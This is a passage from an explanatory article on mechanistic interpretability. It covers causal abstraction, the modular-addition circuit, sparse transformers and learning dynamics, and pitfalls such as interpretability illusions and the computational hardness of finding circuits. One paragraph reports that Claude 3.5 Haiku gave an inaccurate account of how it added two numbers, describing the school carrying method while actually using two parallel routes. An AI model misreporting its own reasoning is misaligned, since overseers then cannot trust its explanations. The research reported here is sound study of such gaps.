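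The network held the three numbers separately up to layer 4 and only their total by layer 11. Between these layers, the hypothesis that it sums the first two numbers first fit better than the hypotheses for the other two pairs, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has no access to the third number when it processes the second. But none of the partial sums fully explained these layers. Pîslar and colleagues concluded that the network computes the answer differently for different inputs, and proposed combining several simple algorithms, using each for the inputs it explains. They warn that a hypothesis with no intermediate steps passes the test trivially, so a good score is stronger evidence when the algorithm has more structure.

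Causal abstraction is the closest counterpart to model-driven neuroscience. It turns Kaplan and Craver's mapping requirement into an experiment. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes a simpler method, mediation analysis, as a special case of the general theory. Mediation analysis measures how much of an input's effect on the output passes through a chosen set of units.

The hypothesis-led method has the same weakness as model-driven neuroscience, because somebody has to think of the algorithm before they can test for it. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel routes. One estimates that the sum is near 92, the other works out that it ends in 5, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the 1, the method taught in school. A researcher who tested only for the school method would have ruled it out without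 discovering the two routes.

### The modular addition network

Neel Nanda and colleagues achieved the best-known early success of this approach in 2023, when they worked out the complete algorithm that a small transformer had learned for modular addition. Barez and colleagues list this work with the studies that extended the search for circuits from image networks to transformers. Modular addition is the arithmetic of clocks, in which numbers start again from 0 when they reach a limit. The limit was 113 in this network, but a 12-hour clock shows how the algorithm works.

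The network's weights for each number rose and fell in regular waves. This suggested that it placed the numbers around a circle and added them by adding angles. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees. To add 7 and 8, add 210 and 240 degrees to get 450, which is one full turn and 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock. The network can represent an angle by its sine and cosine, and school trigonometry supplies the rule for adding two angles:

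cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

The network then scores each possible answer c to the sum a + b:

score = cos(30° × (a + b − c))

The right answer scores 1, but the hours on either side score 0.87, which leaves little room for error. To widen the gap, the network uses several circles on which the numbers advance at different speeds. On a second circle where each hour counts for 150 degrees, the neighbouring hours score −0.87. Adding the two scores gives 2 for the right answer, 0 for its neighbours and at most 1 for any other hour, so the lead over the best wrong answer grows from 0.13 to 1.

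Nanda and colleagues then tested the algorithm they had written down. If it was right, the network's answers should depend only on waves of a few frequencies. Removing these waves from its activity made the answers much worse, while removing everything else left them at least as good as before.

This resembles the work of Hodgkin and Huxley, who also drew the form of an equation from regularities in their measurements and then tested its predictions. Nanda and colleagues had direct access to the network's parts, whereas biologists took decades to find the moving charges in the nerve membrane. Their choice of problem also helped, because mathematicians had long known that waves are a natural way to describe arithmetic on a circle. No such theory exists for most of what a language model does.

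### Networks trained to be readable

Engineers can train a network to be less tangled from the start instead of untangling it afterwards. Bricken and colleagues tried this by allowing very few neurons to be active at once, but gave up on the approach in 2023. They explain the failure with a network that has one on-or-off neuron and four equally common situations, each followed by a different word. If the neuron is on in only one situation, the network predicts that word perfectly and splits its probability evenly among the other three words the rest of the time. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on in two situations, the network always splits its probability evenly between two words, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron that responds to two situations, even without superposition.

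Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, restricted the connections instead. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, until only about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest networks. Each neuron could then exchange information with only a few others. The team trained these networks on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string of text with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that could do it. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary "dense" networks that predicted code equally well.

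The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first layer, a "quote detector" neuron is active for both single and double quotation marks, while a "quote type" neuron is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention layer uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies the "quote type" value to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

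Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far and compares the result with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, a list with one open bracket has an average of 0.1 and a nested list with two has 0.2, so the circuit can tell them apart. But if the inner list continues until the text reaches 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05, and the network should wrongly supply only one bracket.

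Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit and then found it in the full network. They also predicted that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would make the network close a simple list twice, and it did. Dense networks of similar ability also made errors on long lists. These predictions are good evidence of mechanistic understanding because the team could say in advance which unfamiliar inputs would make the network fail, and why.

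In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether single weights in sparse networks have a meaning of their own. They set one weight to zero, found the places in a text where the network's predictions changed most, and had a language model write short rules describing those places. One weight, for example, mattered mostly around words such as "called" and "shouted". A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied repaired at least 75 percent of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else repaired at most 25 percent. On new text, 15 and 9.6 percent of the nonzero weights in two sparse networks had rules that reliably passed, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 percent in two dense networks.

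Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense networks of the same ability, so Gao and colleagues do not expect anyone to build a leading model this way. They would like to use sparse networks as "model organisms", much as physiologists chose the squid for its giant axon. They have also begun to train sparse networks alongside dense ones, with a translation between the two at every layer. When they changed the quote type represented in one sparse network and translated the change, the dense network became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark.

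This work is closest to the search for readable models in the neuroscience dispute. It resembles Kevin Miller and colleagues' disentangled networks, which are penalized for every memory they carry forward. In both cases, researchers choose a constraint in advance and the data determine what the network learns within it.

### A theory of how networks learn

Simon and colleagues want to explain the training process that produces circuits and features. They call their programme "learning mechanics", by analogy with the branch of physics that calculates how objects move under forces. In training, the things that move are the weights θ, and the usual rule for moving them is:

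θ ← θ − η∇L

L is the loss, ∇L describes how it would change if each weight were raised slightly, and η is the step size. This rule is known exactly, but with billions of weights nobody can predict what it will produce. Simon and colleagues think simpler laws hold for quantities such as the overall error.

They begin with cases that mathematicians can solve completely, such as deep linear networks, which have several layers but no thresholds. The smallest has two weights, a and b, and multiplies its input by both. Suppose the product ab should be 1, the loss is ½(1 − ab)², both weights start at 0.1 and η is 0.5. After each step, the product is:

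0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.11, 0.23, 0.43, 0.71, 0.93, 1.00

Almost nothing seems to happen at first, then most of the learning takes place in a few steps. A network with a single weight that started at 0.01 would go to 0.51, 0.75 and 0.88, learning fastest at the beginning. The slow start comes from having two layers, because each weight's step is proportional to the other weight, and both are small. For very small steps, the product p approaches its target s according to:

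dp/dt = 2p(s − p)

While p is small, it grows at a rate of about 2s, so larger targets take less time to learn. A network made of many such pairs should therefore learn the strongest relations in its data first. An experimenter can check this by saving the weights during training.

Simon and colleagues also cite results for infinitely wide networks, which are easier to analyse than finite ones, and studies of how settings such as the step size affect training. Other evidence comes from behaviour that recurs across very different networks, and from simple empirical laws. Gokce and Schrimpf's equations for how brain scores rise with computation are examples of such laws.

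This is the most theory-led programme, and its founders ask for precise predictions that experiments can refute. Unlike Hodgkin and Huxley's work, it mainly aims to describe averages over a whole network rather than how any one part works. Simon and colleagues compare it to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. They expect the two to help each other, with a theory of training providing firmer foundations for the study of features and circuits.

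## How far mechanistic claims about trained networks hold

Researchers can experiment on a trained network far more freely than on a brain, but they can still misread the results. Hu and colleagues argue that mechanistic interpretability has good tools for finding features and circuits but no general logic for deciding what those findings prove. This problem arises even with the simplest kind of finding, that a network's activity contains some piece of information.

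### Information that the network does not use

A probe can recover a value from a network's activity even if the network doesn't use that value. Suppose a network adds two numbers, a and b. One unit holds a + b, another holds a − b, and the output copies the first unit. A probe can recover a exactly by averaging the two units. For a = 3 and b = 4, the units hold 7 and −1, so the probe gives 3. If an experimenter changes the −1 to −5, the probe gives 1, but the network still outputs 7.

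Hu and colleagues cite two 2021 studies of language models. One found that models encoded grammatical properties that their task did not require. The other found that the accuracy with which a probe could read a property was a poor guide to how much the property mattered to the model's behaviour. Likewise, experimenters can decode an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object.

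### Parts that matter for unknown reasons

Silencing part of a network can show that the network depends on that part without showing what the part does. The size of the effect can also mislead, because the rest of the network responds to the silencing.

Suppose part A adds 4 to the score of the right answer, and a later part, B, adds half of the remaining gap between the score and 6. Normally B adds 1, and the score is 5. If A is removed, B adds 3, and the score is 3. Removing A lowers the score by only 2, so an experimenter who relied on that drop would credit A with half of its real contribution. Recording B would reveal the mistake, because B's contribution triples when A is gone.

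Language models can also compensate for damage. Hu and colleagues report that when Rushing and Nanda switched off attention heads, the separate units of an attention layer, later parts of the model partly made up for the loss. The amount of this "self-repair" varied between inputs.

An intervention can also exaggerate a part's importance. Briefly silencing one song region in a zebra finch disrupts the bird's singing at once, but birds that lose the region permanently sing badly for a while and then recover. The sudden silencing apparently upsets downstream circuits, so the immediate effect does not measure what the region itself contributes.

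Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers name the operation they think a part performs and use it to predict where and when the effect of a change will appear, which later quantities will shift, and which will stay the same.

### Interventions that point to the wrong place

Even interchange interventions, which swap activity between runs, can identify a site that the network does not normally use.

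Suppose a network copies a number from its input to its output, using three units. Unit 1 holds the number but has no connection to the output. Unit 2 is always 0. Unit 3 also holds the number. The output is unit 3 plus twice unit 2. For an input of 3, the units hold 3, 0 and 3, and the output is 3.

A researcher suspects that the network stores the number in the sum of units 1 and 2. To test this, they replace that sum with its value from a run with an input of 7 and leave the difference between the two units unchanged. Units 1 and 2 now hold 5 and 2, so the output is 2 × 2 + 3 = 7. The test succeeds for every pair of inputs because the swap activates unit 2, which is normally inactive, even though the network normally carries the number through unit 3.

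Makelov and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" of this kind in 2024. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the practical criticisms of such methods and notes that other researchers have disputed some of those criticisms. In the example, the researcher could have spotted the problem by noticing that unit 2 is always 0 in a normal run, or by silencing unit 3 and seeing the output fail.

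According to Hu and colleagues, the effect of moving activity between runs of a network can also vary with how researchers corrupt the input and how they score the output. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, cite doubts about whether finding where a network stores something tells engineers where to edit it.

### Several explanations of one network

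Even a tiny network can have more than one good explanation. The network below takes two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1. It adds up the effects of its active units and outputs 1 if the total is above ½.

| Unit | Active when | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a is 1 and b is 0 | +1 |
| 2 | b is 1 and a is 0 | +1 |
| 3 | At least one of them is 1 | +1 |
| 4 | Both are 1 | −1 |

The network computes exclusive-or, so it outputs 1 when exactly one of its two input numbers is 1. Units 1 and 2 alone give the right answer for all four possible inputs, and so do units 3 and 4 alone. A researcher who isolated units 1 and 2 would say that the network detects when one number is 1 and the other is 0, while one who isolated units 3 and 4 would say that it checks whether at least one number is 1 and then rules out the case where both are.

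Lesion results complicate the explanation. The network still gets every answer right after losing unit 1, 2 or 3, but after losing unit 4 it wrongly outputs 1 when both numbers are 1. Yet the circuit made of units 1 and 2 works without unit 4. A full account has to include all four units, because the network computes the answer in two ways and adds the results.

Researchers have found the same ambiguity in real networks. Méloux and colleagues (2025), cited by Sutter and colleagues, showed that many algorithms can be matched to one network. Even for a single algorithm, several subspaces of the network's activity can pass the interchange test with a perfect score.

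### Features that change from run to run

Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. Hu and colleagues report that autoencoders trained separately on the same network can find different individual features, although the features span roughly the same subspace.

Two autoencoders trained on the same network can learn different features. Suppose the network represents the 12 hours of a clock as evenly spaced points on a circle, like the network that learned modular addition. The four features of one autoencoder might point at 12, 3, 6 and 9 o'clock, while those of another, trained from a different random start, might point at 1, 4, 7 and 10. Turning the circle by one hour moves the 12 points onto one another, so both autoencoders reconstruct the activity equally well and incur the same penalty. Someone who saw only one autoencoder might report that the network has a "3 o'clock" feature. The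 two autoencoders share only the plane that contains the circle, so a claim about the plane is safer.

A feature that people can interpret may not be something the network learned. Korean and English text consist of different tokens, so they produce different activity even in a network with random weights, and an autoencoder could find a "Korean" feature there. Researchers can check for this by training another autoencoder on an untrained copy of the network. If the same feature appears, it probably reflects the text rather than anything the network learned.

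### When any algorithm fits any network

To test a proposed algorithm by causal abstraction, researchers need an alignment map, a function that converts a layer's activity into the algorithm's variables and converts them back after a swap. Early studies matched variables to particular neurons. Later ones allowed linear maps, which can combine many neurons but only by weighted sums. The definition of causal abstraction requires neither restriction, and there is growing evidence that networks encode some information nonlinearly.

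Sutter and colleagues proved that without a restriction on the map, the method stops telling researchers anything. Any algorithm that solves a task can then be matched perfectly to any network that solves it, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can.
- Every layer's activity differs for every input, so no information about the input is lost.
- In every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
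- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

In the network that adds three numbers, for example, suppose the hypothesis is that a layer holds the sum of the first two, and the input is (1, 2, 3). Since the layer's activity is unique to this input, an unrestricted map can label it "3 so far, 3 left to add". The researcher then replaces the first 3 with 9. The map has to turn "9 so far, 3 left to add" back into activity, and it can produce any pattern that makes the network answer 12. The network therefore appears to follow the algorithm even though the addition took place in the map.

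The proof shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether training could find one. In one task, a small network received two pairs of items and had to answer yes if both pairs matched or if neither did. The proposed algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. With linear maps, the swaps worked much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, which suggests that the two intermediate results are easiest to find early in the network. With a flexible map, itself a small neural network, the scores were nearly perfect in every layer, so they no longer gave evidence of where those results are easiest to find. Flexible maps scored over 80 percent even on a network with random weights.

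The other main experiment used language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as one where Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, for which the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. The two smallest models never learned the task, but Sutter and colleagues could still align the algorithm with them. The flexible map scored 100 percent with untrained models of every size.

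The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps. The most flexible map gave nearly perfect scores throughout training, while the scores of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's performance. Linear maps therefore seem preferable, because their scores at least depended on what the model could do. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, and the copying network above shows that even a linear map can pick out the wrong site. Researchers therefore have to choose between linear maps, which may miss variables the model uses, and more flexible maps, which can find variables that aren't there.

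### Why finding circuits is hard

A researcher who wants the smallest set of units that can reproduce a network's answer by itself needs a method that avoids checking every possible set, because the number of sets doubles with each extra unit.

Adolfi and colleagues proved that many such problems are NP-hard in multilayer perceptrons, which consist of plain layers of units and also form part of every transformer. Most computer scientists believe that no method can solve an NP-hard problem reasonably quickly in every case. The table gives some of their results for circuits that have to work only on given inputs.

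| What the researcher wants to find | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| A set of units, below a given size, that reproduces the answer by itself | NP-hard |
| A set below a given size whose removal changes the answer | NP-hard |
| A set below a given size that changes the answer when its activity comes from another run | NP-hard |
| Units that respond to one group of inputs and not to another | Can be done quickly |
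| A set of any size that reproduces the answer, plus one unit it cannot do without | Can be done quickly |

The hard problems stay hard even if an approximate answer is enough. For example, no fast method can guarantee finding a circuit whose size is within a fixed number of units of the smallest. Finding a circuit that works for every possible input is harder still, because even checking one candidate could mean trying every input. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits that look right on a test dataset often fail on other data.

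The last row of the table describes what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit. A researcher can find one by deleting units until the answers change. In the exclusive-or network, deleting units 1 and 2 changes nothing, but then deleting unit 3 does. The result is a circuit of units 3 and 4, with unit 3 as the breaking point. Deleting units in the order 3, 4, 1 gives a circuit of units 1 and 2. Deleting unit 4 first breaks the network immediately, so the result is all four units. Adolfi and colleagues point out that a popular program for finding circuits also removes one component at a time and leaves it out if the removal does little harm. This would explain why the program often finds useful circuits, and why those circuits can contain unnecessary parts and vary with the settings.

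These worst-case results rule out a fast method that works for all networks, including ones built to be difficult, but the networks people train may be easier. Finding values that make a logical formula true is also NP-hard, yet modern programs solve many large formulas that arise in practice. Adolfi and colleagues proved that some of the circuit problems can be translated into this formula problem, so researchers could use the same programs to solve them. Other problems become manageable when some quantity is small. For example, testing whether an answer survives the loss of any combination of ten chosen units takes at most 1,024 trials.

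Adolfi and colleagues are not very optimistic that trained networks are easy cases, because existing methods often give conflicting answers. They still conclude that the results "should not paralyze efforts" to interpret networks, and recommend looking for questions that are both useful and tractable. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) addresses the automated search for circuits with provable guarantees.

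Part of the theoretical case has recently become weaker. Adolfi and colleagues also proved that many of the problems are W[1]-hard, which suggests that they stay difficult even when the network has few layers or the circuit is small. One reason to believe this, as *On W[1]-Hardness as Evidence for Intractability* explains, is that a fast method for such problems would contradict the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI proved the hypothesis false in October 2026, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports, so this reason no longer applies. The NP-hardness results do not depend on the hypothesis, and the refutation makes no practical difference so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the new algorithm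 amounts to exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

Complexity limits apply to brains as well. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, argued that understanding a circuit would remain computationally hard even without many of the practical obstacles to studying it. *Complexity-theoretic limits on ANN reverse-engineering* challenges the common belief that easy access to a network's parts gives cognitive scientists a shortcut to theories of the mind. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) goes further and proves that, under certain assumptions, no general procedure can reverse-engineer every circuit, however long it runs. It also describes standard systems for which the task is possible.

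### Ways to check an explanation

One of several ways to catch these errors is to run the same analysis where there is nothing to find. For example, researchers can give every word a random label and train a probe to predict the labels from the network's activity. Suppose a flexible probe gets 97 percent of real grammatical labels right and 95 percent of random ones, while a simple probe gets 94 and 60 percent. The flexible probe is evidently good at memorising, so the simple probe's result is better evidence about the network. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers have also used this control with causal abstraction, but that the field never agreed on how complex a probe should be.

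Another check is to plant a known circuit in a network and see whether a method recovers it. In the small exclusive-or network, for example, a method that returned only units 1 and 2 would find a working circuit but miss half of the design.

Researchers can also hold out some interventions for testing. In an additional experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained the alignment map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names. The map scored perfectly on the familiar names but poorly on the new ones, which shows that it depended on the names used in training. They describe the maps in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting, and think that performance on new inputs should count heavily when judging a map. This standard is sensible, but their flexible maps passed the ordinary test on new examples, so the new inputs need to differ from the training data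 in a way that matters.

Some researchers would judge an explanation by what it lets people predict or fix, and would accept several explanations if all of them pass. Barez and colleagues distinguish this "pragmatic" approach from an "ambitious" one that aims for complete understanding. The pragmatic standard can be hard to meet. Both two-unit circuits predict every normal answer of the exclusive-or network, but neither correctly predicts the effect of removing each unit from the whole network. Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit did well by this standard because it let researchers predict which unfamiliar lists would make the network fail.

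Successful control is weaker evidence of understanding than successful prediction. In the copying network, the researcher could set the output to any number by changing units 1 and 2, despite being wrong about how the number normally reaches the output. That may be enough for an engineer who only wants to set the output. But if the engineer deleted those two units to stop the network from copying numbers, it would still copy them.

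### A procedure for mechanistic claims

Hu and colleagues turn many of these lessons into five principles, plus a "principle 0" about measurement that applies to all the others. As a procedure, they look like this:

| Principle | Question | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does the result depend on how it was measured? | Repeat it with another measure or another way of disturbing the network |
| 1 | Is this the right kind of object? | Treat the choice of neuron, feature, circuit or larger pattern as a hypothesis, and look for evidence at neighbouring levels |
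| 2 | Does the network use the information? | Remove or change it and check what happens later in the network |
| 3 | What does the part do? | Name its operation, then run an intervention on which rival accounts disagree |
| 4 | How do the parts depend on one another? | Disturb particular inputs, outputs and paths, and measure the steps between them |
| 5 | What stays the same elsewhere? | Repeat the analysis across tasks, training runs and models, then reconsider the answer to principle 1 |

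They do not expect every study to cover all of this or to follow the order. Someone who finds a neuron that responds to one concept might first check whether the rest of the layer still carries that information without it. In the prefrontal cortex, experimenters could still decode which task an animal was doing after they left out the neurons that responded selectively to the task.

An experiment on mice illustrates principle 4. A movement-planning area in each half of the brain becomes active before the animal moves. Each side might sustain this activity alone, or the two might depend on each other. Li and colleagues reported in 2016 that when they briefly silenced one side, its normal activity returned soon afterwards. When they silenced both, normal activity did not return before the end of the waiting period. The best explanation is that either side can hold the plan and restore it in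 the other, which silencing one side alone could not have shown.

Principle 5 can change what a researcher claims to have found. Studies of language models have found that a circuit's algorithm stays fairly constant across training and model sizes, while the components that carry it out change. In that case, the algorithm is a better object of study than any one component. For the autoencoders on the clock, the plane is likewise a better object of study than the "3 o'clock" feature.

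The procedure is useful mainly because it makes researchers state which question a result answers. Researchers who follow every principle must still work out how much evidence is enough at each stage, how flexible an alignment map may be, and how to find the right hypothesis in a large network.

### From a model to the world

Scientists increasingly hope to learn about cells or proteins by interpreting networks trained on scientific data. This requires another inference, because even if researchers have correctly identified a mechanism in the network, nature may produce the same data in a different way. The network that predicted orbits accurately without learning Newton's law is an example.

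Protein models provide the most encouraging results. Posner and colleagues describe work applying sparse autoencoders to models such as ESM-2, which learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins. Some of the features the autoencoders found matched binding sites, where a protein attaches to other molecules, and others matched common structural patterns. Biologists had already identified these sites and patterns by other means, so the match is independent evidence that the features correspond to something real.

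Researchers can still find matches by luck. Comparing 10,000 features with 100 kinds of site takes a million comparisons, so if each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of looking like a good match by accident, about ten will. Researchers should therefore confirm each match on proteins they did not use to find it.

The results for single-cell models are less encouraging. Geneformer and scGPT learn from measurements of which genes are active in individual cells. Posner and colleagues report that the models' attention patterns mostly follow co-expression, meaning which genes tend to be active together. Researchers had hoped the patterns would reveal which genes regulate which others.

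As with correlated neurons, measurements from undisturbed cells cannot show whether gene A switches on gene B or a third gene switches on both. A model trained on these measurements can therefore use A to predict B even if A has no effect on B, and training on more of them would not separate the two cases.

Protein models may have done better partly because of evolution. Organisms with a mutation that damages an important binding site often leave fewer descendants, so the surviving sequences carry traces of which changes are harmful. In this sense, natural selection resembles a large set of interventions. The comparison is also uneven, because a feature that marks a binding site only shows where molecules bind, while claims about gene regulation are causal and need stronger evidence.

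Hu and colleagues treat a mechanism found in a model as a source of hypotheses about the world, which researchers then have to test without relying on the interpretation that suggested them. The right test depends on the claim:

| Claim | Independent test |
|---|---|
| A feature marks a known kind of binding site | Compare it with laboratory data on new proteins |
| An unstudied protein binds a molecule at the place a feature marks | Change the amino acids there and measure binding |
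| Gene A regulates gene B | Switch off gene A in living cells and measure gene B |
| The retina times its response using the pathways found in a network | Block one of the matching pathways in a real retina and record the timing |

If researchers conclude from a model that gene A affects gene B, but B does not change when biologists switch off A, the researchers can look for the mistake by switching off A in the model's input. If the model predicts that B will change, the model is wrong about the cell, and if it predicts no change, the model is right about this case and the researchers misinterpreted it. With single-cell models, much of the error seems to come from the models themselves, since they predict the effects of disturbing genes no better than simpler methods do.
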